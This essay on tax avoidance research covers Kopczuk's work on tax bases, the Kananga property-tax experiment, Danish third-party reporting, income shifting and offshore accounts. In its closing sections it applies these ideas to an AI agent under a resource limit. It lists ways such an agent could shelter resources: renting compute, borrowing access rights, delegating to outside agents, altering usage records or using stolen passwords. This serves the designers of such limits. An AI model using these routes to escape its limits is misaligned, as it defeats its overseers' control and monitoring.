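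Suppose the government taxes top incomes at a rate t and sheltered income at a lower rate s. If raising t by a little makes a high earner move a dollar into a shelter, the government loses t and recovers s. The top rate that makes the most of these responses is

t* = (1 + s × a × e₂ + a × e₃) / (1 + a × e),

where e = e₁ + e₂ + e₃, at least if there is little sheltering to begin with and people earn what they produce. The number a describes how incomes are spread out above the threshold for the top rate. It equals the average income above the threshold divided by the amount by which that average exceeds the threshold, and is about 1.5 in the United States. The formula gives no weight to what high earners lose, so it sets an upper limit on the rate.

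Leaving bargaining aside for now, the best top rate is 57% if the total elasticity is 0.5 and the whole response is real. If avoidance makes up 0.3 of the 0.5 and the government taxes sheltered income at zero, the best rate is still 57%, because the government loses the same revenue either way. This is Feldstein's point that the reason for a response doesn't matter. If the government taxes sheltered income at 20%, it recovers some of the revenue and the best rate rises to 62%.

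If the government broadens the base so that sheltered income faces the same rate as other income, nobody gains by sheltering. The avoidance elasticity falls to zero, leaving only the real elasticity of 0.2, and the best top rate rises to 1/(1 + 1.5 × 0.2), or 77%. Whether the response was avoidance or real didn't matter while the base was fixed, but it determines how much the government gains by changing the base.

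Piketty and colleagues conclude that a large avoidance elasticity is a symptom of a poorly designed tax system. They attribute the real elasticity, by contrast, to deep preferences about work and consumption that a government can't change.

The jump to 77% assumes that closing the shelter costs nothing. Closing shelters that exist only because the law creates them, such as the exemption for fringe benefits or for interest on local government bonds, may cost almost nothing. Taxing cash businesses and offshore accounts costs far more, because the government has trouble finding the income. Piketty and colleagues expect that a rich country with good records and international cooperation could make avoidance by top earners very small, but that a developing country with many informal businesses could not. Lobbyists may also defend shelters that would cost little to close.

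A government can also have good reasons to tax two kinds of income differently. For example, it may want to tax capital income less than labor income if capital income responds more strongly to taxes. Owners of small businesses can then lower their taxes by paying themselves in dividends instead of wages. In the model, the easier this switch is, the closer the two rates should be. If switching is very easy, the rates should be nearly equal, at a level based on the average real elasticity. The government can still raise revenue at that level.

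Closing shelters can reduce only the part of the elasticity that comes from avoidance, and Piketty and colleagues estimated that this part was small. In the 2011 version of their paper, they compared 18 rich countries since the 1970s and found that the top 1%'s share of income had risen most where top tax rates had fallen most. They put the total long-run elasticity at about 0.5. If this were mainly avoidance, lower rates would have led high-earning Americans to report more ordinary income and less in lightly taxed forms such as capital gains, and their total income would have changed little. But the top 1%'s share of US income rose almost as much with capital gains included as without them. The researchers concluded that the avoidance elasticity was below 0.1 and used zero in their preferred estimate.

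That estimate divides the rest into a real elasticity of at most 0.2 and a bargaining elasticity of at least 0.3, which gives a best top rate of 83%. The rate is high because of bargaining, and closing shelters would add little to it. But the estimate of the bargaining elasticity rests on the finding that countries that cut their top rates did not grow faster, which is weak evidence. The researchers say that such comparisons require "unduly strong" assumptions and call the exercise a first step. The low figure for avoidance is also uncertain, since capital gains are only one of the forms into which high earners can shift income.

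## Evidence that the base and enforcement change the response

Economists can find out whether policy changes the elasticity only when the tax base or enforcement varies separately from the tax rate. That seldom happens, because legislators tend to change rates and deductions in the same law.

### The US Tax Reform Act of 1986

The 1986 Act is the best-known example. It cut tax rates and removed many of the ways to reduce taxable income. It ended a deduction for two-earner couples, began to phase out the deduction for interest on personal debts, and raised the threshold for deducting medical bills from 5% to 7.5% of income. It also restricted "passive losses", which are losses from businesses that an investor owns but does not help to run. Many tax shelters of the time had depended on them.

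The Act raised the standard deduction, a less dramatic change that affected more people. American taxpayers either list each deduction they claim (itemize) or take the standard deduction, a fixed amount that needs no receipts. Raising it meant that fewer people gained by itemizing. In a large sample of tax returns, the share who itemized fell from 39% in 1985 to 29% in 1988. In the same sample, the average breadth of the tax base (b) rose from 0.880 to 0.927, while the average tax rate on an extra dollar fell from 21.2% to 18.4%.

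The reform mostly restored a tax base that had been shrinking. The base's breadth was 0.926 in 1979, before a 1981 law added deductions and inflation made itemizing worthwhile for more people.

### How deductions change the response

These figures come from Kopczuk (2004), *Tax Bases, Tax Rates and the Elasticity of Reported Income*, which tests the main idea of the 2002 model on real taxpayers. The test relies on changes in the law that broadened the base far more for some people than for others. A tenant with nothing to deduct has a breadth of 1 before and after such a change. A homeowner who used to deduct a quarter of their income and now takes the standard deduction goes from 0.75 to 1.

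The data follow the same people from 1979 to 1990. Kopczuk compared each person's tax return with their return three years later, which gave about 41,000 comparisons. A gap of three years is long enough to reduce the effect of retiming and short enough to keep the 1981 and 1986 reforms apart. The equation is

Δ ln(income) = e₀ × Δ ln(1 − t) + k × Δ[(1 − b) × ln(1 − t)] + other factors,

where Δ means the change over three years and 1 − b is the share of income that the person can deduct. The elasticity is then e₀ + k(1 − b). The first number, e₀, is the elasticity of someone with no deductions, and k measures how much deductions add to it. If k were zero, everyone would have the same elasticity whatever the tax base.

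People partly choose their own deductions, and their tax rate depends on their income, so a simple comparison could not separate cause from effect. Kopczuk therefore took each person's earlier return, adjusted it for inflation, and calculated what their tax rate and deductible share would have been under the later law if they had changed nothing. He used only these predicted changes to identify the effect. The study also accounts for the faster growth of top incomes in the 1980s and the tendency of people to earn less after an unusually good year, both of which would change incomes even if taxes stayed the same.

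For married taxpayers, the result is

e = 0.086 + 0.942 × (1 − b).

A couple with no deductions would hardly respond to tax rates, since their estimated elasticity of 0.086 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The elasticity would be 0.18 for a couple who can deduct 10% of their income and 0.37 for a couple who can deduct 30%. If the tax rate rose from 30% to 37%, the couple with 10% deductions would report about 1.8% less income, and the couple with 30% deductions about 3.7% less.

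Between 1985 and 1988, the average deductible share fell from 12.0% to 7.3%, which lowered the elasticity from 0.199 to 0.155. The waste from raising an extra dollar of revenue, meaning the cost to taxpayers beyond that dollar, fell from 5.7 cents to 3.6 cents. If the reform had cut tax rates without broadening the base, the waste would have fallen only to 4.7 cents, so about half of the improvement came from the broader base.

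The study also suggests that the rich respond more to taxes because they deduct more. The estimates of k are similar for married couples at different income levels, but deductions alone imply an elasticity of 0.285 for people with incomes above $100,000, compared with 0.157 for those below $30,000. If this is right, the rich aren't inherently more inclined to avoid tax, and a government could reduce their response by changing the rules that apply to them.

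### How far to trust the estimates

The estimate of k, 0.942, is fairly imprecise. An earlier version of the paper with the same results, Kopczuk (2003), gives a standard error of 0.257, so the true value could plausibly be 50% lower or higher. The calculation for the 1986 reform also combines estimates for married taxpayers with the average tax base of everyone, including single people. Married couples in the study deducted about 16% of their income, which implies a higher elasticity of 0.24.

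The results for single people vary so much that Kopczuk considers them meaningless. Many of these people were probably young and starting work, so their incomes jumped for reasons unrelated to tax. When single and married taxpayers are combined, the elasticity falls only from 0.57 to 0.52.

Comparing tax returns from before and after the 1986 reform doesn't show that a broader base lowers the elasticity. When Kopczuk compared only 1985 with 1988, or only 1980 with 1983, none of the estimated elasticities was distinguishable from zero. Samples that covered several years but left out one of the two major reforms gave results broadly like the main ones, though the estimates shifted. Kopczuk concludes that the effect is hard to identify from a single reform, and probably impossible to identify without several years of data. The fall from 0.199 to 0.155 is therefore a projection from the whole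 period rather than a direct observation.

The study also measures something different from the elasticity in the 2002 model. Kopczuk uses broad income, which is nearly everything people had to report on their tax returns apart from capital gains, before any deductions. This avoids a problem with taxable income, which rises when Congress abolishes a deduction even if nobody changes their behavior. But it also leaves out the response in the model. If a household moves $5,000 of its spending from taxed goods to deductible ones, its taxable income falls by $5,000 and its broad income stays the same. The estimate of 0.942 is only coincidentally close to the 1 implied by the model's simplest version. Kopczuk expects taxable income to respond more strongly than broad income and to depend more on the tax base, though theory allows the opposite.

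It is harder to explain why people with more deductions would cut their *total* reported income by more when tax rates rise. Kopczuk suggests that a higher rate makes deductible expenses such as medical care relatively cheap, and that people then work less. This is a little surprising, because cheaper goods usually give people more reason to earn money. Another possibility is that people with many deductions also have other ways to keep income off their tax returns, such as fringe benefits. In that case, abolishing the deductions might reduce the response by less than the estimate implies.

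Most of the differences in breadth come from whether people itemize, so the study provides little evidence about any particular deduction. It leaves out the limits on passive losses because tax returns from before and after the reform don't record those losses consistently. It also doesn't track income across different taxes, although many businesses moved from the corporate tax to the personal tax after 1986.

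### A randomized experiment in Kananga

Better evidence comes from Kananga, a city of 1.6 million people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *The State Capacity Ceiling on Tax Rates* (Bergeron, Tourek and Weigel, 2024) describes a 2018 experiment in which the provincial government randomly assigned property tax rates to the owners of 38,028 properties there. The tax was a flat annual fee of about $2 for most houses and $9 for those built from durable materials. Some owners owed the full fee, and others owed 17%, 33% or 50% less. Each owner's tax letter gave only the amount due, and fewer than 3% of the owners surveyed knew about the reductions.

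Few people paid, but many more did so when the fee was lower:

| Fee | Owners who paid | Revenue per property (Congolese francs) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fee | 5.6% | 217 |
| 17% lower | 6.7% | 196 |
| 33% lower | 10% | 253 |
| 50% lower | 13% | 246 |

The government was charging too much even if it cared only about revenue. To find the best fee, write T for the fee as a share of the full one. A straight line through the results gives

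share of owners who pay = 0.203 − 0.154 × T.

Revenue is T times this share and is largest when T = 0.203 / (2 × 0.154), or 0.66. The government would raise the most money by cutting the fee by about a third.

If stricter enforcement persuaded another 5% of owners to pay at every fee, the first number in the equation would rise from 0.203 to 0.253, and the best fee would rise from 66% to 82% of the full fee. A higher fee brings in more from each owner who still pays, so when more owners pay, the added revenue can make up for losing a few of them.

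Bergeron and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, in some tax letters, chosen at random, the government warned that refusing to pay could lead to an audit and investigation. Other letters carried only a reminder that paying the tax was important. The best fee was 55% of the full one among owners who received the reminder and 78%, about 40% higher, among those who received the warning. This test covered only 2,665 properties because the government introduced the messages late in the campaign. Fitting a curve to the same data instead of a straight line gives a larger difference, from 35% to 77%.

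The warning presumably worked by changing what owners expected, since the government rarely punished homeowners who didn't pay. In a later survey, owners who had received a warning were somewhat more likely to say they expected penalties for not paying, but the difference could be due to chance.

The second test used the tax collectors. Each month, the government paired collectors at random and sent each pair to two randomly chosen neighborhoods. Some collectors persuaded many more owners to pay than others did. These more successful collectors made more visits, and the owners in their neighborhoods thought penalties were more likely. Bergeron and colleagues estimate that replacing the weakest quarter of collectors with average ones would raise the best fee by 42%, almost the same as the warning's effect.

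They also calculated what a government would lose by setting the fee separately from enforcement. If it first cut the fee to the best level for its existing collectors and then replaced the weakest quarter of them, revenue would rise by 61%. If it instead set the fee to suit the improved group of collectors, revenue would rise by 77%. Setting the fee without considering changes in enforcement is the same mistake as choosing a tax rate while taking the tax base as given.

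The Kananga experiment is the cleanest test of whether policy changes the response, because both the fee and the enforcement were assigned at random. Owners with high and low fees were therefore alike on average, as were those with strict and lenient collectors. In the American data, people's own decisions affected how much they could deduct, and Kopczuk had to remove that influence statistically.

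However, the experiment tested enforcement, not breadth. The tax applied to the same properties throughout, and the owners who responded did so by not paying, which is evasion. The results don't show what happens when a government starts to tax something it used to leave out. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be catching more violations of a limit without counting more of the agent's resources toward it.

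The size of the effect may also be specific to places like Kananga. Fewer than one in ten owners paid the tax, and the government did not accept partial payments, so a small change in the tax could decide whether an owner paid all of it or none. Bergeron and colleagues caution that their results apply mainly to other states with very weak tax collection.

### Who reports the income

Denmark collects taxes far more effectively, and much of its enforcement happens before anyone files a return. Through third-party reporting, employers and banks tell the tax authority what they have paid people. A person has little to gain by understating a salary that their employer has already reported.

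Henrik Kleven and colleagues measured how third-party reporting affects tax evasion in an experiment published in 2011. The Danish tax authority selected more than 40,000 taxpayers and thoroughly audited a random half of them. The auditors found almost no evasion on income reported by third parties, but a great deal on self-reported income. The next year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection of taxpayers. The letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was little evasion to deter.

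The same people were therefore honest about one kind of income and much less honest about another, which suggests that Denmark's low overall evasion rate owes more to its reporting system than to unusual honesty. The researchers also found that higher tax rates led to more evasion of self-reported income, but this effect was small compared with legal avoidance and other responses. Better reporting can therefore nearly eliminate evasion of the income it covers while leaving much of the response to tax rates in place.

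Neisser finds a similar pattern when comparing countries. Where third parties report more income, estimated elasticities are lower for income before deductions. There is no such relationship for income after deductions. Third parties don't usually report deductions, so a tax authority may know exactly what someone earned but still have to rely on that person's account of their deductions.

### Six Danish tax regimes

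Denmark has also changed its tax base several times. In *Taxing the Unresponsive*, Bingley and Lanot (2026) used the same method to estimate elasticities under six tax regimes between 1980 and 2022. The method relies on thresholds where the tax rate jumps. People who can control their reported income have a reason to keep it just below the threshold, so tax returns bunch there, and the size of the bunch indicates the elasticity.

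Danish employees had an elasticity of reported income of about 0.01 under all six tax regimes. For the self-employed, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.45, depending on how easily the tax rules let them shift income. If the self-employed kept 10% less of each extra dollar, they would report about 0.5% less income under the regime with the lowest elasticity and 4.5% less under the one with the highest.

The Danish evidence is closer to a test of the tax base than the Kananga experiment, although the tax regimes were not randomly assigned. The Danish economy and the mix of self-employed people both changed a great deal over the 42 years. The stable results for employees are only a little reassuring, because an elasticity that is already close to zero can't fall much further.

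Economists disagree about why employees respond so little. *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, by Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, also uses Danish tax records and emphasizes the difficulty of adjusting. Employers set working hours, and finding a job with different hours takes effort, so people may ignore small tax changes even if they would respond to large ones. If so, the low figure for employees understates how much they would like to respond.

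Bingley and Lanot studied job changers, who should find it easier to adjust. They concluded that the main obstacle is the rules and institutions that determine what employees report, rather than infrequent chances to adjust. On this view, an employee could want to pay less tax as much as a self-employed person does, but be much less able to reduce it.

Bunching can also miss responses by people whose incomes are far from a threshold. Kleven and Schultz instead studied a series of Danish tax reforms and found clear responses in taxable income. An elasticity of 0.01 for employees therefore doesn't mean Danish tax rates have no effect on them.

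### Companies in sixteen countries

The choice of method can affect the estimated elasticity as much as the tax system does. Using American tax returns from 1985 and 1988, Kopczuk obtained an elasticity of about 0.8 when he excluded people with tax rates below 22%, as some earlier studies had done. Excluding people with incomes below $10,000 instead gave less than 0.4, and excluding those below $30,000 gave almost zero. If economists used the first method in one country and the third in another, the two countries' taxpayers would look very different even if they behaved identically.

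*The Elasticity of Corporate Taxable Income Across Countries* avoids this problem by applying the same method in every country it studies. A company pays no tax on an extra dollar of profit while it is making a loss, but pays the full rate once it is profitable. This gives companies a reason to report profits close to zero, and the researchers measured how many did so. Tax records usually can't leave the country, so researchers with access to each country's records ran the same analysis there.

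*Corporate tax responsiveness varies across countries* (Patel, Bilicka and Seegert, 2026) reports that features of the tax system account for roughly half of the variation in elasticities between countries. Companies tend to respond more to taxes where the rules on losses are flexible or where companies have more scope to shift income. The rest of the variation is related to the kinds of companies in each country and to broader features of its economy, such as foreign investment. Raising an extra dollar of revenue wastes a few cents in some countries and nearly 80 cents in others.

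These are correlations among only sixteen countries, and in some of them cause and effect may be reversed. For example, Patel and colleagues find that companies tend to respond less where tax rates are higher. High rates might reduce the response, but governments may also set high rates because they know their companies respond little. The estimates also can't separate real changes in business activity from changes in what companies report.

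A reform in Slovakia provides more direct evidence about the rules on losses. In *Tax Loss Carry-Forwards and the Elasticity of Corporate Taxable Income*, Bukovina, Lichard and colleagues (2023) studied a change that let more companies subtract losses from earlier years from their current profits. As soon as companies could use the new deduction, the number bunching at the tax thresholds and the estimated elasticity both rose sharply. The companies and the economy could hardly have changed that quickly, so the deduction is the most likely cause. Part of the response was a change in timing, because companies could choose the year in which to use a loss.

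### What the studies show together

If deductions increase the response to taxes, income after deductions should have a higher elasticity than income before them. In Neisser's collection of studies, the average elasticity is 0.403 after deductions and 0.287 before. However, the gap depends heavily on the estimation method, with some methods showing almost no difference and others a very large one. Across methods, the typical estimate ranges from 0.05 to 0.12 before deductions and from 0.07 to 0.83 after them.

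Selective reporting makes the averages even less reliable. Researchers may not publish studies that find no clear effect, or may prefer results that resemble well-known ones. An influential 2002 paper by Jon Gruber and Emmanuel Saez put the elasticity at 0.4, and economists generally expect a value between 0 and 1. Neisser finds suspiciously many estimates between 0 and 0.4 and just below 1, along with signs that researchers favored statistically significant results.

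Neisser finds that selective reporting pushes elasticity estimates for income before deductions upward. It pushes estimates for income after deductions in both directions, but mostly downward. If so, the true gap between the two, which reflects the effect of deductions, is probably wider than the gap between the published averages.

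## When closing one shelter fills another

Most estimates of the elasticity measure how the income under one tax responds to that tax's own rate. But income that disappears from one tax return often turns up on another. Kopczuk therefore writes the revenue that a government collects from a group of people as

R(t) = t × I(t) + O(t),

where I is the income under the tax in question and O is everything else the same people pay, including corporate tax, sales tax and fines for evasion. When the tax rate rises slightly, revenue changes by

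I + t × dI/dt + dO/dt.

The first term is the extra tax on existing income, and the elasticity gives the second. It says nothing about the third.

Suppose one member of the household that pays 30% income tax gives up $10,000 of salary and bills for the same work through a small company, which pays corporate tax at 20%. The income tax loses $3,000, which is the gross leakage, or the amount that leaves one tax base. The corporate tax gains $2,000, so the net leakage, or the amount that leaves all the tax bases, is only $1,000. Both are measured in revenue rather than income because, as Kopczuk points out, incomes that face different taxes can't simply be added together.

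The difference can be large. Let f be the share of the missing income that reappears under another tax, and s the rate it faces there. For a small increase in the top rate, the share of the expected revenue that the government loses is then

a × e × (t − f × s) / (1 − t),

where a again describes how top incomes are spread out. Saez and colleagues apply this to the top 1% of Americans, with a tax rate of 35%, an elasticity of 0.5 and a equal to 1.6. If none of the missing income reappears, the government loses 43% of the expected revenue. If half of it reappears and faces a 30% tax, the loss falls to 25%. The waste per extra dollar of revenue drops from 76 cents to about 33, and the revenue-maximizing top rate rises from 56% to 62%.

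Other taxes can also lose revenue. American states tax almost the same income as the federal government does, so when people report less income to one, they report less to the other. Someone who works less will probably spend less too, which reduces sales tax revenue. In these cases net leakage is larger than gross leakage, and a study of one tax underestimates the waste.

### American businesses after 1986

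The best-known case of income moving between tax bases followed the US reform of 1986. An ordinary American company, or C corporation, pays corporate tax on its profits. A company with few shareholders can choose to become an S corporation, whose profits count as its owners' personal income. S corporations and partnerships are called pass-throughs because their profits pass through to the owners' tax returns.

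The reform cut the top personal rate to 28% and the corporate rate from 46% to 34%. By 1988 the top personal rate was below the corporate rate for the first time since the federal income tax began. Slemrod (1996), in *High-Income Families and the Tax Changes of the 1980s*, reports that 375,000 companies filed for S status in the first half of 1987, compared with about 150,000 per half-year from 1983 to 1986. S corporations filed 22% of all corporate tax returns in 1985 and 42% in 1990. Their net income rose from $8.3 billion in 1986 to $32.3 billion in 1990.

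At the 1988 rates, a dollar of profit that moved from a C corporation to an S corporation with a highly paid owner brought in 28 cents of personal tax and cost the government 34 cents of corporate tax. An economist who looked only at personal tax returns would think the lower rates had produced a dollar of new income and 28 cents of new revenue. The government lost at least 6 cents overall, and more if the C corporation would have paid out taxable dividends.

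This problem affected some of the earliest and highest elasticity estimates. Slemrod examined an early version of Feldstein's study of the reform, in which the most heavily taxed group contained only 57 taxpayers. Nearly three-quarters of that group's income growth came from partnerships and S corporations. A single taxpayer, whose S-corporation income went from about $5,000 to over $3 million, accounted for almost half of the growth from those two sources. This person may have owned a small company that did very well, or part of a large C corporation that became an S corporation.

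Changes of status explain only some of the rise in top incomes. In Slemrod's larger samples, the reported income of the top 0.5% grew by $137.5 billion between 1984 and 1990, after inflation. S corporation income accounted for 20% of this growth and wages for 41%. Companies also had reasons to switch besides tax rates. The same law repealed a rule that had let C corporations avoid one of two layers of capital gains tax when they sold assets, and it toughened the minimum tax on C corporations.

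Income can move between the corporate and personal tax bases even if no company changes its status, for example when a company pays its executives in stock options instead of wages. Gordon and Slemrod (2000), in *Are "Real" Responses to Taxes Simply Income Shifting*, looked for such movement in US data going back to 1965. They found that when corporate tax rates rose relative to personal ones, people reported more personal income and companies reported less profit, even after allowing for changes in companies' debts and assets. National trends over a few decades can't rule out other causes. But the pattern suggests that income shifting partly explains both the growing concentration of personal income and the decline in corporate profitability, which economists had treated as separate puzzles.

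The move to pass-throughs continued long after the reform. Equitable Growth's *Preferential pass-through tax rates and the declining share of labor income* reports that pass-throughs' share of US business income rose from 20.7% in 1980 to 54.2% in 2011. So the law that closed many personal tax shelters and, by Kopczuk's estimates, lowered the elasticity also helped shrink the corporate tax base.

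### Why shifting is hard to measure

Kopczuk considers income shifting the "biggest weakness" of the empirical research on taxable income. Feldstein's argument required economists to estimate only one response, but when people shift income from one tax to another, economists also need to estimate how much those people's payments of every other tax change.

Tax authorities seldom link a person's records to those of the businesses they own, and linking them to sales taxes is even harder. Even with perfect records, researchers would have to decide whose taxes to include. The profits of a company with three owners can be divided among them, but a change in its taxes may also affect its workers and suppliers. If someone moves to another state to pay less tax, the new state collects part of the revenue that the old state loses.

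Slemrod raised the problem in 1998, and Kopczuk thinks that researchers have still not dealt with it adequately. His suggested remedy is to study total revenue over time,

Σ (tᵢ × Iᵢ + Oᵢ) / (1 + r)ⁱ,

where i counts the years after a reform is announced and r is an interest rate that makes later revenue worth less. This sum would include income that people move to another tax and income that they move to another year. Few countries have the records to calculate it, but studies in Uruguay and Denmark each cover part of it.

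Uruguay raised tax rates on the highest labor incomes in 2012. *How do Top Earners Respond to Taxation?* (Giaccobasso, Bergolo and colleagues, 2025) linked each person's records across several taxes and compared people within the top 1% whose rates changed by different amounts. Those who kept reporting labor income had an elasticity of 0.77, which is fairly high. Others left the labor tax base altogether, and some of them moved to the corporate tax or the tax on capital income, which both had lower, flat rates. On the study's scale, the response of leaving the labor tax was 2.64. The moves to the corporate and capital taxes were 0.79 and 0.75, so they could account for a little over half of that response.

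The reform still raised revenue. The researchers put its waste at 27% of the revenue the government would have gained if nobody had responded. But it did little to reduce inequality, probably because it applied to few people and some of them could report their income where it was taxed less. The researchers conclude that a government that raises top rates to reduce inequality should also limit this kind of income shifting.

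In Denmark, the self-employed can shift income from one year to another by leaving profits in their business. Suppose a higher tax rate starts at 400,000 kroner, and a carpenter earns 500,000 one year and 300,000 the next. If she leaves 100,000 in the business in the good year and takes it out in the bad one, she reports exactly 400,000 both times. She eventually reports all her income but never pays the higher rate. There is a reasonable case for allowing this, since otherwise she would pay more tax than an employee who earned 400,000 every year.

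Shifting income between years complicates estimates based on bunching at tax thresholds, because the carpenter looks like someone who limits her work to avoid the higher rate. Le Maire and Schjerning (2013), in *Tax bunching, income shifting and self-employment*, extended the method to separate income shifting from reduced work. Their earlier outline of the project, *Tax-Bunching, Income Switching and Self-Employment* (2010), proposed using the tax records of the entire Danish population from 1994 to 2001. The usual method gives an elasticity of 0.43 to 0.53 for the self-employed. Removing shifts between years lowers it to 0.14 to 0.20, so more than half of the apparent response was a change in when people reported their income.

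In both countries, a researcher who looked at only one tax in one year would have overestimated how much income the government lost. When a government closes a single shelter, the same narrow view can make the policy look more successful than it is.

### Ecuador checks revenue but not costs

A company pays tax on its profit, which is its revenue minus its costs. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority began large-scale checks of the revenue companies reported. It added up what each company's customers said they had bought from it, along with credit card sales, exports and bank interest. It then emailed almost 8,000 companies whose tax returns showed less revenue than this total and asked them to correct the returns.

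Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, compared the returns from before and after the emails. They had no randomly chosen control group, but companies that received no email almost never amended an old return, so the emails very likely caused the changes. The returns covered years that were already over, so the companies could change what they reported but not what they had done.

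Between 80% and 90% of the companies never filed an amended return. Those that raised their reported revenue after learning the authority's figure added about 93 cents for each dollar of the gap. In an earlier round, the emails mentioned a gap without giving its size, and companies disclosed only 36 cents per dollar.

But the companies also reported 96 cents of extra costs for every dollar of extra revenue. Their taxable profit rose by only 3.7 cents per dollar the authority had found. Ecuadorian companies distribute 15% of their profit to employees and pay 25% tax on the rest, so this works out to less than one cent of tax. If the companies had left their costs unchanged, the authority would have collected about 20 cents.

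Some of the extra costs may have been real. Auditors in Ecuador look for companies whose profit is low compared with their revenue, so a company that hides revenue has a reason to hide costs too. 26% of all returns listed lower costs than supplier and import records implied. A company that admits to more sales might then also claim the costs it had hidden with them.

But honest corrections are unlikely to be the main explanation. More than a quarter of the companies that received emails had originally reported no revenue, and over half of the gaps were larger than $50,000. Companies also tended to add costs that are hard to check, most often under "Other Administrative Costs". The authority would have needed full audits to tell real costs from invented ones, and automatic checks are supposed to avoid that expense.

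### Offshore accounts and London property

Governments had more success with offshore bank accounts. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD designed in 2014, banks report accounts held by foreigners, and the information goes automatically to the tax authority in the owner's home country. More than 100 countries were taking part by 2022. The standard covers financial assets such as bank deposits and shares, even when people hold them through a shell company, but it does not cover real estate.

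*Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?* (Bomare and Le Guern Herry, 2022) provides the best evidence on the effects of this omission. It uses the land registry's list of properties in England and Wales that foreign companies bought. About 90% of these purchases involved companies registered in tax havens, and the registry doesn't show who owns the companies.

Bomare and Le Guern Herry got around this with the Panama Papers and other leaks, which reveal the owners of many shell companies. People from different parts of the world use different havens, so the researchers could compare havens whose customers came mainly from countries that adopted the standard with havens whose customers came mainly from countries that did not. For 14 years, companies from both groups of havens had bought similar amounts of British property. Once countries committed to the standard, purchases from the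 first group rose sharply relative to those from the second.

The researchers also matched the leaks to individual purchases. They could identify the owners in only about 4% of cases, but in those cases too, people from the participating countries bought more. Many of the buyers lived in Britain, so some of what looked like foreign investment was British money coming back from abroad.

The researchers estimate that the standard moved £16–19 billion into property in England and Wales between 2013 and 2016. If people did the same elsewhere, 24–27% of the money that left tax havens because of the standard went into real estate. The worldwide figure is rough because it extends results from one property market to all of them, and because the registry listed prices for only 36% of the purchases, so the researchers had to predict the rest.

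Besides buying property, some people moved their accounts to the United States, which did not join the standard, and others used trusts or bought a second citizenship. But some brought their money home and declared it. According to the EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026), automatic reporting may have closed up to 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap, the tax that Danes owed on wealth abroad but didn't pay.

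### When closing one shelter is worthwhile

The measures in Ecuador and the reporting standard each exposed something that had been hidden but left a substitute for it hidden. The results differed because almost all of the newly visible money in Ecuador escaped again, while a good part of the offshore wealth did not.

How much has to stay taxed depends on how heavily the government taxed the old shelter. Suppose the government taxes salaries at 30% and company cars at 10%, and employees take $100 of their pay as cars. The government then raises the rate on cars to 30%. Employees now take some of the $100 as salary or cars, taxed at the full rate, and the rest as free travel, which the government doesn't tax.

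| Amount that ends up fully taxed | Revenue before | Revenue after |
|---|---|---|
| $75 | $10 | $22.50 |
| $33 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $10 | $3 |

Write h for the share that ends up fully taxed, s₀ for the tax rate on the old shelter and s₁ for the rate on the new one. Closing the old shelter raises revenue if

h × t + (1 − h) × s₁ > s₀.

In the example, h has to be more than a third. If income in the old shelter was untaxed, any positive h is enough. This is why reporting undeclared bank accounts was a fairly safe reform even though it left out property. Closing a shelter is riskier when the government already taxes it at a moderate rate, as with the small company and its 20% corporate tax, and people could move their income somewhere untaxed.

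The government also has some control over h, because people with hidden accounts are more likely to declare them if doing so costs little. Voluntary declarations jumped around 2014 in Norway, where an amnesty imposed no penalties. There was no such jump in Britain, which charged penalties, and Bomare and Le Guern Herry suggest that British evaders bought property instead.

Closing a shelter can leave a household worse off without raising any revenue. Suppose a household loses 5 cents of value on each dollar it takes as an untaxed car. If the government closes that shelter and the household switches to untaxed travel, where it loses 20 cents per dollar, the household is 15 cents worse off and the government has gained nothing. Relocated avoidance is therefore usually worse than no change, since people were already using the shelter that suited them best. The exception is when the extra cost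 benefits someone else, as in Chetty's objection. Relocation can also hurt bystanders. Bomare and Le Guern Herry cite earlier research which found that foreign investment raises the prices of cheap British homes as well as expensive ones.

Closing one shelter could even reduce the tax collected on income that the shelter never covered. A consultant who sets up a company to replace one lost tax break may find it easy to run the rest of their income through it too. Carrillo and colleagues show that something similar could happen in theory with the companies in Ecuador. If auditors look at profit as a percentage of revenue, an extra $1,000 of profit adds a full percentage point for a company that reports $100,000 of revenue, but only a tenth of a point for one that reports $1 million. A company that has to admit to higher revenue therefore gets less protection against an audit from each dollar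 of profit it declares, and might choose to declare less profit. In one of the three rounds of emails, reported costs rose by $1.03 for each extra dollar of reported revenue, but this is too close to $1 to be evidence of the effect.

Kopczuk and Slemrod's 2002 model leaves out these possibilities because it treats all goods as equally close substitutes for one another. Real shelters form groups of close substitutes. For someone hiding wealth, a London apartment owned through a shell company is a much better replacement for a Swiss bank account than most other untaxed things are. Adding the account to the tax base raises the base's breadth (b), but may lower the avoidance elasticity by less than the model implies while the apartment remains available.

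The breadth of a reform is therefore not enough to predict how much avoidance it will prevent. The same could be true of a limit on an AI agent's resources if some of the uncounted resources are close substitutes for the counted ones. A government gains more by closing a group of similar shelters together than by closing the same number of unrelated ones. In a summary of their study, Carrillo and colleagues say that automatic checks could become useful as they cover more transactions and as authorities get better at monitoring what the checks leave out. Bomare and Le Guern Herry want the reporting standard to cover every type of asset. For real estate, governments would first need registers that record the people behind the companies that own property, and many governments don't have these yet.

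## Restating the model for an agent under a resource limit

Most of the tax vocabulary also applies to an agent under a resource limit. But a designer and a tax collector want opposite responses, and some of the tax results depend on what the tax collector wants.

### Tax terms and their counterparts

| Tax | AI agent |
|---|---|
| Tax base | The resources that the limit counts, such as compute the agent owns |
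| Tax rate | Strictness (t), the share of a counted resource's value that a penalty takes away |
| Shelter | Rented compute, borrowed access rights, or work delegated to another agent |
| Evasion | Using a stolen password or altering the usage records |
| Real response | A change in the total power the agent holds |
| Retiming | Acquiring resources before the limit takes effect |
| Audit | Checking the logs of what the agent did |
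| Third-party reporting | Usage records from a cloud provider or a bank |
| Revenue | No counterpart |

Logging is only roughly like auditing. A tax audit is a search for income that the law already taxes. Checking logs can likewise reveal that an agent broke the limit's rules, but it can also reveal compute that the agent rented within the rules. The designer can then start to count rentals, so logging can help broaden the measure as well as enforce it. But logs cover only the systems that produce them, so if an agent rents compute from a company whose records the designer can't see, the designer has to rely on the agent's own account, much as the Danish tax authority relies on the self-employed to report their own income.

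Delegation is a shelter only if the limit doesn't cover the agent that receives the work. Docker's shared allowance covers subagents, but not an outside agent that does the work as a favor or in exchange for something.

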